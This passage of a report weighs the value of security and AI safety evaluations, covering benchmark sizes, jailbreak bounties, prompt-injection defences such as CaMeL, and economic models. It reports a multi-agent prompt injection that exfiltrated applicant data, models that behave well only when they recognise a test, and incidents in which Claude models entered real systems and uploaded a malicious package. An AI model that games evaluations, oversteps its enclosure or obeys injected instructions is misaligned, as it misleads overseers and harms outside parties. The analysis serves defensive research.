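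A single harmful answer that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can give it. For a defender who fears one catastrophic answer, that may matter more than any estimate of how often the model gives harmful answers.

### Eight benchmarks measured by size

Kaur applies these calculations to eight published test suites. Four of them show the range:

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% | Chance that a model with a 0.1% harm rate passes with no failures |
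|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 15% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 19% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 23% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59% | 12% |

A test needs 299 prompts for a model with a 1% harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing with no harmful responses. Seven of the eight suites are large enough. For a 0.1% harm rate, the test needs about 3,000 prompts, and none of the suites is close to that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two models with harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a laboratory would need about 3,700 prompts for each.

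The audit measures only the size of the suites. Kaur assumes the same harm rates for all eight, although XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The audit is a good guide to what a test of a given length could prove if every prompt measured the right thing.

Many suites also contain several versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so these suites provide less evidence than their size suggests. If AdvBench consisted of families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a standard correction would reduce its 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% harm rate. The prompts also don't resemble ordinary use. By two measures of similarity, prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar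 to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list. Suppose a team's full campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts from a benchmark at a 0.1% harm rate. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds only to two-thirds. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a team's failure reassuring.

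To use this method, a laboratory needs to know how often the team succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and few laboratories publish that figure. The laboratory also has to count the whole campaign as one trial, because prompts are not independent tests when an expert adapts each one to the previous answer.

### Where preferences return

The likelihood ratio itself contains no preferences, but τ does. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Releasing the system is the cheaper choice on average if the odds after the test are no more than 1/L. Since those odds are O₀ × Λ, the test result has to satisfy:

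Λ ≤ 1/(L × O₀)

In the ship-or-fix example, the same evidence leads two managers to different decisions. For the risk-neutral manager, shipping a flawed system costs $4.5 million more than fixing it, and an unnecessary fix wastes $500,000, so L is 9. The cautious manager counts the breach as a $20 million loss, which raises L to 39. Both start with a 20% chance of a flaw, so O₀ is 0.25 and their thresholds are 0.44 and 0.10. A clean result from the test that finds 80% of flaws has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. This is below the risk-neutral manager's threshold but above the cautious manager's, so the first would ship the system and the second would fix it.

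The number of clean benchmark prompts needed before releasing a model also depends on the decision-maker. Starting from even odds that the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, the risk-neutral manager would need 437 and the cautious one 728. AdvBench has enough prompts only for the risk-neutral manager. Kaur calculates that a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay would need 915 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate and 92,097 at 0.01%.

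L and O₀ matter only through their product. If a risk-neutral manager thought there was a 52% chance of a flaw instead of 20%, their threshold would be almost the same as the cautious manager's. An outsider who sees a manager demand more testing can't tell whether the manager is more afraid of the loss or more doubtful about the system.

Choosing the hypotheses also requires judgement, because someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable before the tester can calculate the likelihood ratio. With 520 clean prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 if the acceptable rate is 0.05%, but 0.63 if it is 0.01%.

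A producer could still publish the likelihood ratio for several pairs of harm rates and let each customer apply their own threshold. That would be more useful than announcing that a system passed. But like Blackwell's ranking of tests, the ratio does not give the monetary value of testing.

### Pricing a break-in

Attack cost is in dollars, so it looks much closer to a value. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He thought producers neglected security because customers couldn't tell a secure product from an insecure one, and that this measure would let them compare products.

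The producer finds a lower limit on this cost by offering a standing reward for every new vulnerability and fixing each one that people report. Once the reports stop, the producer can claim that breaking the system costs at least as much as the reward. Schechter's example is the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used in its encryption. To avoid overpaying for easy flaws, the producer can start with a small reward and raise it gradually. Anyone who finds a flaw and waits for a higher reward risks losing it to someone else.

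Buying an exploit, meaning a working method of attack, puts an upper limit on the cost of attacking a product. If someone sells one for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price. A company can also buy an exploit for a competitor's product and advertise the result. Schechter suggests that a trusted third party should confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw, so that the competitor can't repair it at the buyer's expense.

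The upper limit is convincing because somebody produced the exploit at that price. The lower limit is inferred from a lack of reports, which can have other causes. Few capable people may have heard about the reward, or someone may have found a flaw and sold it elsewhere. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an online guide to the trade in vulnerabilities, describes software companies' rewards as the lowest-paying part of the market and governments as the highest-paying. Governments also want exclusive use and expect the seller to keep the exploit working. If a government offers more than the software's producer, a lack of reports doesn't show that nobody has found a flaw.

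Searchers' risk aversion can also affect this measure. Suppose an attempt to find a flaw costs $15,000 in time and equipment and succeeds one time in ten. Finding a flaw then costs $150,000 on average, which is less than a reward of $200,000. A freelancer who can afford only one attempt may still decline, because there is a 90% chance of losing $15,000. A large criminal group could pay for 50 attempts and expect a profit. If nobody reports a flaw, the producer might conclude that the cost to break is at least $200,000, when it is $150,000 for that group.

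### HAWK

HAWK shows how quickly a cost to break can fall. It is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today. In June 2023 they submitted it to a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was one of 40 candidates in the first round and one of 14 in the second. In May 2026, after 18 months of further evaluation, it became one of nine in the third, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

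The HAWK scheme relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a simple grid that the owner has disguised, and anyone who can undo the disguise has the secret key. HAWK's security rests on the belief that undoing it is extremely hard.

Researchers already knew where that belief might fail. In 2024, a group found a symmetry of the lattice that made one of HAWK's original assumptions false, and the designers rewrote the assumption to exclude it. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, then proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of symmetry could recover keys much faster. This would halve the number of bits of security, and each bit doubles an attacker's work. Pulles is one of HAWK's designers. When NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in 2026, it named "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge, according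 to a message in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on a public mailing list.

Within weeks, several copies of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working together, found the missing symmetry, as Anthropic describes in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One copy rejected the crucial idea as unworkable, but another made it work. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, gives the proof.

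Anthropic told the Hawk team about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The team withdrew the scheme the next day, explaining that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameter size, would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes.

The $100,000 is the cost of discovering the attack. The cost of running it depends on the size of the key:

| Version | Estimated operations before | Estimated operations after |
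|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The first row comes from Anthropic and the other two from *Beyond LWE* (2026), a study of what would happen to modern cryptography if a related mathematical problem became easy. The attack cut the work needed to break the test version by a factor of about 67 million, and Anthropic's code can break that version in a few hours. But a machine performing 10^18 operations a second would still need about ten million years to recover a HAWK-512 key.

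Schechter's definition includes the cost of exploiting the flaw, so by that measure HAWK-512 is still far too expensive for anyone to break. But the attack destroyed its safety margin, and with it the case for choosing HAWK over its rivals. No defender lost anything, because nobody had deployed HAWK-512, and the discovery was valuable because it changed the decision about which scheme to choose.

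Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, finds it worrying that the attack combined tools experts already had and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. A reward of $100,000 might have gone unclaimed during the two years of expert review, and the designers could then have reported that the scheme would cost at least that much to break. In the summer of 2026 the price of a thorough search fell, although the scheme itself hadn't changed.

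An upper limit on the cost of an attack holds until someone repairs the flaw, but a lower limit can fail whenever searching for flaws gets cheaper. An attack on SCION's cryptography could also defeat its verified router, because the proofs assume perfect cryptography.

The $100,000 is also the price of one successful search, whereas Schechter's measure is an expected cost. If each search cost $100,000 and an attacker expected nine out of ten to fail, the expected cost of a successful attack would be $1 million.

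### From attack cost to value

Schechter suggests that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts, which commodity software allows. An exploit that costs $100,000 and works against 1,000 firms costs $100 per firm. A product with more customers therefore needs to be more expensive to break.

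The comparison also uses the attacker's gain, which may be very different from the defender's loss. A gang might collect a $500,000 ransom from an attack that costs the victim $8.7 million. Whether a higher attack cost helps the victim depends on who wants to attack and what they hope to gain. *Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) therefore separates a program's security strength, measured by the cost of finding a vulnerability, from the risk of using the program, which also depends on factors such as the number of potential adversaries.

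Suppose a defender would lose $8.7 million in a breach and faces at most one attacker this year. The defender has a 30% chance of facing an opportunist who would gain $20,000, a 10% chance of facing a gang that would gain $500,000, and a 1% chance of facing a state agency that will pay whatever is necessary. Each attacks only if the gain exceeds the cost of attacking.

| Cost to break | Chance of a breach | Expected loss |
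|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 41% | $3,567,000 |
| $100,000 | 11% | $957,000 |
| $400,000 | 11% | $957,000 |
| $1 million | 1% | $87,000 |

Raising the cost to break from $10,000 to $100,000 saves the defender $2.6 million a year on average. Raising it by another $300,000 saves nothing, because the gang still makes a profit and the opportunist has already given up. The next $600,000 saves $870,000. A producer who knew only the cost to break could not calculate these savings. The savings would also stop once another route to the same loss, such as stealing a password, became cheaper.

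Even with all this information, the defender's attitude to risk matters if some attackers remain. In the example, the state agency leaves a 1% chance of the full loss, so there is no positive sum that every risk-averse defender would pay to raise the cost to $1 million. If the agency had no interest in this defender, raising the cost from $100,000 to $1 million would eliminate the loss, and every risk-averse defender would pay at least $870,000 for a year of that protection. The producer would have to be sure that the cost stayed above $500,000 for the whole year, but an unclaimed reward can't guarantee that.

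## Whether the method works for safety evaluations of AI models

To set a lower bound on the value of a proof, its producer needs five things: a list of attack classes, a proof that rules out at least one of them, data on the cost of the prevented losses, a buyer who bears those losses, and a system that behaves the same way in tests and in use. Whether an AI system meets these requirements depends on which part someone evaluates. The language model is a neural network with a huge number of learned parameters, and nobody can work out its behaviour by inspecting them, but the program around the model can be small and ordinary enough to verify.

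### Confining a model behind a small program

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as an email account or a company database. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's invoice, and the supplier has hidden an instruction in it to forward the firm's accounts. The agent may follow it, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. This attack is called prompt injection, and it resembles SQL injection.

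Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is a design against prompt injection that doesn't rely on the model to resist it. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, a second model reads the text. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
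4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to Bob at the address given in the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the plan already exists, but it could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL therefore needs the labels as well as the two models. With the labels, a policy can block confidential notes from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted source.

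This is selective high assurance applied to AI. Engineers don't have to trust either model, just as they didn't have to trust the camera software on the verified helicopter. The attack class also has a fairly exact definition, which is that untrusted data adds actions to the agent's plan. This definition leaves out some harm, since hidden text can still make a summary false or steer the program towards a branch already in the plan.

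### The cost in unfinished tasks

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The paper reported that agents completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

Other studies have found a larger drop in the number of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The success rate depends heavily on how well a model can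 write a program for data it hasn't seen. The planning model can't look at the tools' output, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

A defender would pay less for a guard that reduces the work an agent completes. If the agent's completed tasks are worth $1 million a year, a fall in its completion rate from 84% to 77% costs about $83,000. Every risk-averse defender would pay at least $870,000 to eliminate a 10% chance of losing $8.7 million, so they would pay at least about $787,000 for a guard that eliminated that risk, provided the lost work was predictable. With a weaker model, the lost work could cost more than the minimum a defender would pay to eliminate the risk.

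By the rule of three, 629 failed attacks show only that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 0.5% of the time. The design is a better reason for confidence, so it matters whether anyone has proved that it works.

### Gaps in the guarantee

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no full proof of security, and they describe two leaks. In the first, an agent's program starts with two switches on. If a secret bank balance is above a threshold, the program turns off the first switch. If the first switch is still on, the program turns off the second. So when the balance is high, the program leaves the second switch on. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so it still treats the second switch as public. An email that depends on that switch reveals that the balance is high.

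The other leak comes from a loop, outside the interpreter, that tries again after a policy blocks a plan. Whether a block occurred can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Both leaks arise at the boundary of what CaMeL tracks, much like the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the code around verified systems.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a third gap, between agents. They connected three agents, each running CaMeL: one to coordinate, one to read a database of job applicants, and one to send messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent over Slack, a messaging service, and the researchers hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. Although each agent followed its own rules, the messaging agent treated the whole request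 as coming from its user and sent the email.

The problem is general. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if two or more agents can pass results to one another and any tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. They tried 949 attacks on each model:

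| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 stopped every attack, but the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model tested. They also ran these tests without policies on data, and adding such policies would probably have lowered task success. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completes only half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on.

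Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because they must interpret images that an attacker may have altered. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to such agents, though some attacks still succeeded. The basic version used about 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended agent, and the version with the strongest checks used 6.6 times as many.

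Later work is adding proofs to good designs. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its interpreter keeps secret and untrusted data from influencing what they shouldn't. The theorem doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes, and programmers can make explicit exceptions to the restrictions. A theorem about information flow also doesn't rule out everything that a benchmark counts as an attack, and in the banking tests, attacks still succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included one.

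*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of the policies themselves, for example that an agent can never use the network after reading a sensitive file. The system monitors what the agent's commands do, so it can also catch a network call inside a script. Nikolaou and colleagues' tool checks a plan before it runs by turning it into a diagram of possible states and searching every path for a violation, such as disconnecting a computer without approval. It sometimes rejects a safe plan because it considers more repetitions of a loop than could happen.

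For this kind of component, a producer can come close to proving that a specific class of attack is impossible. As with any verified software, the customer still has to choose the right policies and block other ways the same loss could happen.

### Proofs about the neural network

There is no comparable proof for a large language model. An out-of-bounds write has an exact definition, but whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and what they already know. Even with an exact definition of a harmful answer, a producer would have to show that no input of any practical length could lead to one.

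Researchers can prove narrower claims. One method, erase-and-check, protects against attacks that add a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt. It deletes tokens in every permitted combination and runs a safety filter on each result. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method deletes, one of the results is the original prompt. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) notes that this works only if the filter recognises that prompt as harmful.

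The number of checks also grows quickly with the number of tokens deleted. For a 100-token prompt, deleting up to two tokens from anywhere takes 5,051 checks, and deleting up to five takes about 79 million. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the whole request.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's experience of attacking its own systems. It cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The paper advises assuming that a model given untrusted input may output anything. CaMeL is built on much the same assumption, so a proof about the guard doesn't require a proof about the model.

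The list of attack classes is also incomplete. MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems, and a narrow question can make the list manageable. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) begins with the decision an evaluation will inform. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow a model that might help software developers attack the infrastructure where they work. The official can ignore skills that such insiders already have and test whether the model helps with the hardest remaining step.

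But Gekker and colleagues concede that listing every threat in advance is often infeasible, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that new capabilities can bring kinds of harm that no benchmark covers. Many entries in these lists, such as "prompts that persuade a model to help with a crime", are also too broad to serve as attack classes for this method, because no single repair stops every attack they include.

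### From red-team hours to a yearly risk

If a developer can't rule out misuse, it can try to make misuse harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from the effort misuse would take. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm.

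The developer first hires skilled testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. For each tester, it plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. A separate team estimates how much time a real user would lose to account bans. The developer adds this time and combines the results into a single curve of requests answered against total time.

The developer then needs four estimates from experts: the number of attempts per year, a; the damage from a success, D; the time t that people are willing to invest; and the probability p(t) that an attempt of that length succeeds. The yearly risk is:

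R = a × D × the average of p(t) over everyone who tries

The safeguards change only p(t). Suppose someone needs two months of work with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and the cost curve shows that evading the safeguards takes another two months. With safeguards, reaching the same chance takes four months. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

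For example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, a success causes $100 million of damage, and evading the safeguards always takes as long as the work itself:

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
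| Expected harm per year | | $3.5 million | $28 million | $7 million |

The assistant adds $24.5 million of expected harm a year without safeguards and $3.5 million with them. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any request, evading the safeguards takes almost no time and the expected harm returns to $28 million. The developer therefore has to keep testing after release. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak was discovered, so a developer that reacted within a month would act before then.

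This is the best available way to get from a test of an AI model to a decision. It doesn't use the buyer's utility function, but it does rely on a great deal of judgement. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but that developers can err on the side of caution. It suits harms that take weeks of questions and answers, because the developer has no time to react if a few answers are enough. The estimate also covers only novices, so developers need a separate one for well-funded groups.

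The safeguards leave some risk, so there is still no positive sum that every risk-averse decision-maker would pay for them. Someone also has to choose the acceptable limit, and that choice depends on their attitude to risk.

### Hours and bounties

Published attack costs vary widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an Anthropic safeguard in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found one, but the safeguard refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put a more usable version online in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four got through every stage, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

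The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported much shorter times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is a large improvement, but seven hours of an expert's time is worth little compared with the damage the safeguard should prevent.

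The public trial took about 925 hours for each person who finished, over 100 times as long as the institute's experts took. The comparison is rough because the systems and tasks differed, but it suggests that testers' skill matters at least as much as their hours. A safety case based on ordinary volunteers could badly overestimate how long an expert would need. The figures also describe particular systems at one point in time, and better tools for finding jailbreaks could make them obsolete, as happened with HAWK.

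### Repair and deterrence

Majumdar and Chavan (October 2026) ask when repeated testing and repair would be enough. They first assume a fixed, finite set of attacks. If every unrepaired attack has at least a chance ε of turning up in each round of testing, every repair works, and later updates never undo one, the defender will eventually stop them all. With N attacks, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most:

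N × (1 − ε)^t

If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 1% chance of being found per round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence of finding them all. If each repair covers a whole family of attacks, and there are ten families with the same 1% chance, 530 rounds are enough.

All three conditions are doubtful for real models. Further training can weaken earlier safeguards, and a model that accepts longer conversations allows attacks that were previously impossible. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender may eventually stop each one but always face others that still work, so repairs would never bring the current risk to zero.

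The second half of the paper brings in the attacker's motives. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender chooses how fast to find flaws, m, and how fast to repair them after a break-in, μ. The attacker then chooses how hard to search. Let v be the attacker's gain for each unit of time that a break-in lasts, r the productivity of the search, and c its cost. The attacker gives up if:

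m × μ ≥ v × r / c

In the paper's illustration, v is 4 and every other parameter starts at 1. The product is 1 and the threshold is 4, so the attacker searches and succeeds half the time. Doubling both the speed of discovery and the speed of repair would deter the attacker completely.

A floor for all risk-averse defenders requires the probability of a loss to be zero, and deterrence achieves this without any proof. But deterrence may cost more on average than accepting some risk. Suppose each extra unit of discovery costs 1.5, each extra unit of repair costs 2, and a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time. Doing nothing costs 4 on average, and the cheapest deterrence costs 3.43. A mixture of slightly faster discovery and faster repair costs 3.03, including expected losses, but leaves a one-in-three chance of a break-in. A risk-neutral defender would choose the mixture, while a sufficiently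 cautious one would choose deterrence.

The chance of a break-in can also rise from zero if the attacker improves. If new tools double the productivity of the attacker's search, the threshold rises to 8, and a defender who had doubled both speeds now faces a 29% chance of a break-in. Majumdar and Chavan say their numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on real attacks. A defender would need to know v, r and c for the most determined attacker, and this approach can't deter an attacker who wants to cause harm whatever the expense.

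### What AI failures cost

Ordinary breach costs are a reasonable starting point for an agent that handles a firm's data, because a stolen customer database costs about the same to deal with whether the thief used a password or a prompt injection. There is still no figure for how often injections would succeed against that firm.

Data on other AI failures are much sparser. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news reports, can show what kinds of harm have occurred. It can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures never made the news. Most entries also have no reliable cost. Benchmarks don't supply these figures either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found only two that explicitly weight failures by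 severity. None of the 40 had checked its results against incidents in real use. There may never be enough cases of catastrophic misuse to calculate an average, so experts have to estimate the damage for a safety case.

Insurance would help if insurers knew how to price these risks, but some are avoiding them. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion might pay the full cost if its chatbot defamed someone, and its premium would not reflect that risk.

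Some insurers also sell separate cover for AI. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a policy from the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If insurers charged less to cover tools that pass a test, the discount would set a minimum value for passing, as a discount could for verified components. So far this is more promising for chatbot mistakes than for catastrophic misuse, where losses from one failure could exceed what any insurer would cover.

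### Losses that fall on other people

The floor assumes that the buyer bears the loss. This is often true when an agent has access to the buyer's bank account or trade secrets, but mostly false for misuse, where the victims may have no connection to the model's developer or its customers.

Suppose a safeguard removes a 1% yearly chance of $50 million of harm, of which the firm using the model would bear $2 million. A risk-averse firm would be willing to pay at least $20,000 a year for the safeguard, which prevents an average of $500,000 of harm a year. If the safeguard costs $100,000 a year, a risk-neutral firm would refuse it, even though its total benefit to the firm and everyone else is five times its cost.

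Willingness to pay is the wrong measure here, even if it is estimated accurately. A regulator should count the whole $500,000. Liability rules could bring the two figures closer by making the firm pay for harm to others, but only up to what the firm can afford. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting total expected harm, which could be measured in dollars or deaths. That limit may be a better basis for release decisions, but a producer can't use it to work out what any customer would pay.

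### Models that recognise a test

An ordinary program gives a tester and a customer the same output for the same input, unless someone has written it to do otherwise. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work out how this would affect a clean test result. They imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be sound or misaligned, where a misaligned assistant prefers to write code with security flaws. The developer tests it 1,000 times, releases it only if every answer is secure, and then uses it 10,000 times.

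| Misaligned model's behaviour | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Flaws after release if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a flaw 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't recognise tests and picks the best rate for its aims | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The clean result is overwhelming evidence of safety in the first row and no evidence in the last, where more tests wouldn't help. The middle row is more encouraging, because the model has to behave well nearly all the time to pass. With 10,000 tests it would still pass 37% of the time, but would then write only about one flaw.

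A model that only sometimes recognizes whether it is being tested can be almost as bad for an evaluation as one that always does. If a model sometimes sees an unmistakable sign that it is in real use, it can behave well until it sees one. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some such cases the developer learns nothing, however many tests they run. Kaur's calculations of what clean results can show don't cover these cases, because they assume that the model doesn't respond to being tested.

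Current models do suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. The institute also found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so testers may not always be able to see when a model suspects a test.

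A test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. The model may suspect a test just as often in real use, in which case it can't use that suspicion to tell the two apart, or it may have good aims and so no reason to behave differently. But a tester who sees only the tests can't establish that either condition holds.

The opposite mistake, treating a real system as a simulation, is also dangerous. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One uploaded a malicious package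 to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

These incidents are evidence against the guard as well as the model. A proof that an agent can't leave its enclosure holds only if someone has set up the enclosure correctly. The models also entered systems owned by outsiders, so Anthropic's willingness to pay for a better boundary doesn't necessarily reflect the owners' losses.

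Even without strategic behaviour, it is hard to know which test to trust. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks' rankings agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok 4.20, for example, ranked least safe on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, but safest on AgentDojo.

Two problems cast doubt on the score. One benchmark gave almost every model the same result, so it could hardly rank them. The AgentDojo results may also be reversed. They show every attack succeeding against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues found success rates of 0% and 1.5% against the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark built from the same tasks. For the eleven models with complete results, the printed scores give an agreement of about 0.19 after correcting for ties. Reversing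 the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56.

If there is such an error, the benchmarks agree more than the study suggests, but still far from perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the safer models on AgentHarm but the second worst on a benchmark that measures whether agents break rules to reach a target. Both results could be right, because the benchmarks cover different dangers. A buyer would have to know which danger matters before using either one.

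### The requirements side by side

The middle column below covers a guard like CaMeL's, placed around an agent that handles the buyer's own data. The last column covers the model's own resistance to misuse.

| Requirement | Guard around an agent | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| A list of attack classes | Met for untrusted data that adds actions to a plan | Partly met: catalogues exist, but they are incomplete and many entries are too broad |
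| Proof that a class is impossible | Partly met: some guards have machine-checked proofs, CaMeL has none, and all depend on policies and settings | Unmet, apart from narrow guarantees about small changes to a prompt |
| Loss data | Partly met: breach costs exist, but not the frequency of successful injections | Unmet for catastrophic misuse; partly met for everyday errors |
| A buyer who bears the loss | Mostly met | Unmet: most of the harm falls on other people |
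| The same behaviour in tests and in use | Met if the settings are the same | Unmet: testers can't yet establish it |
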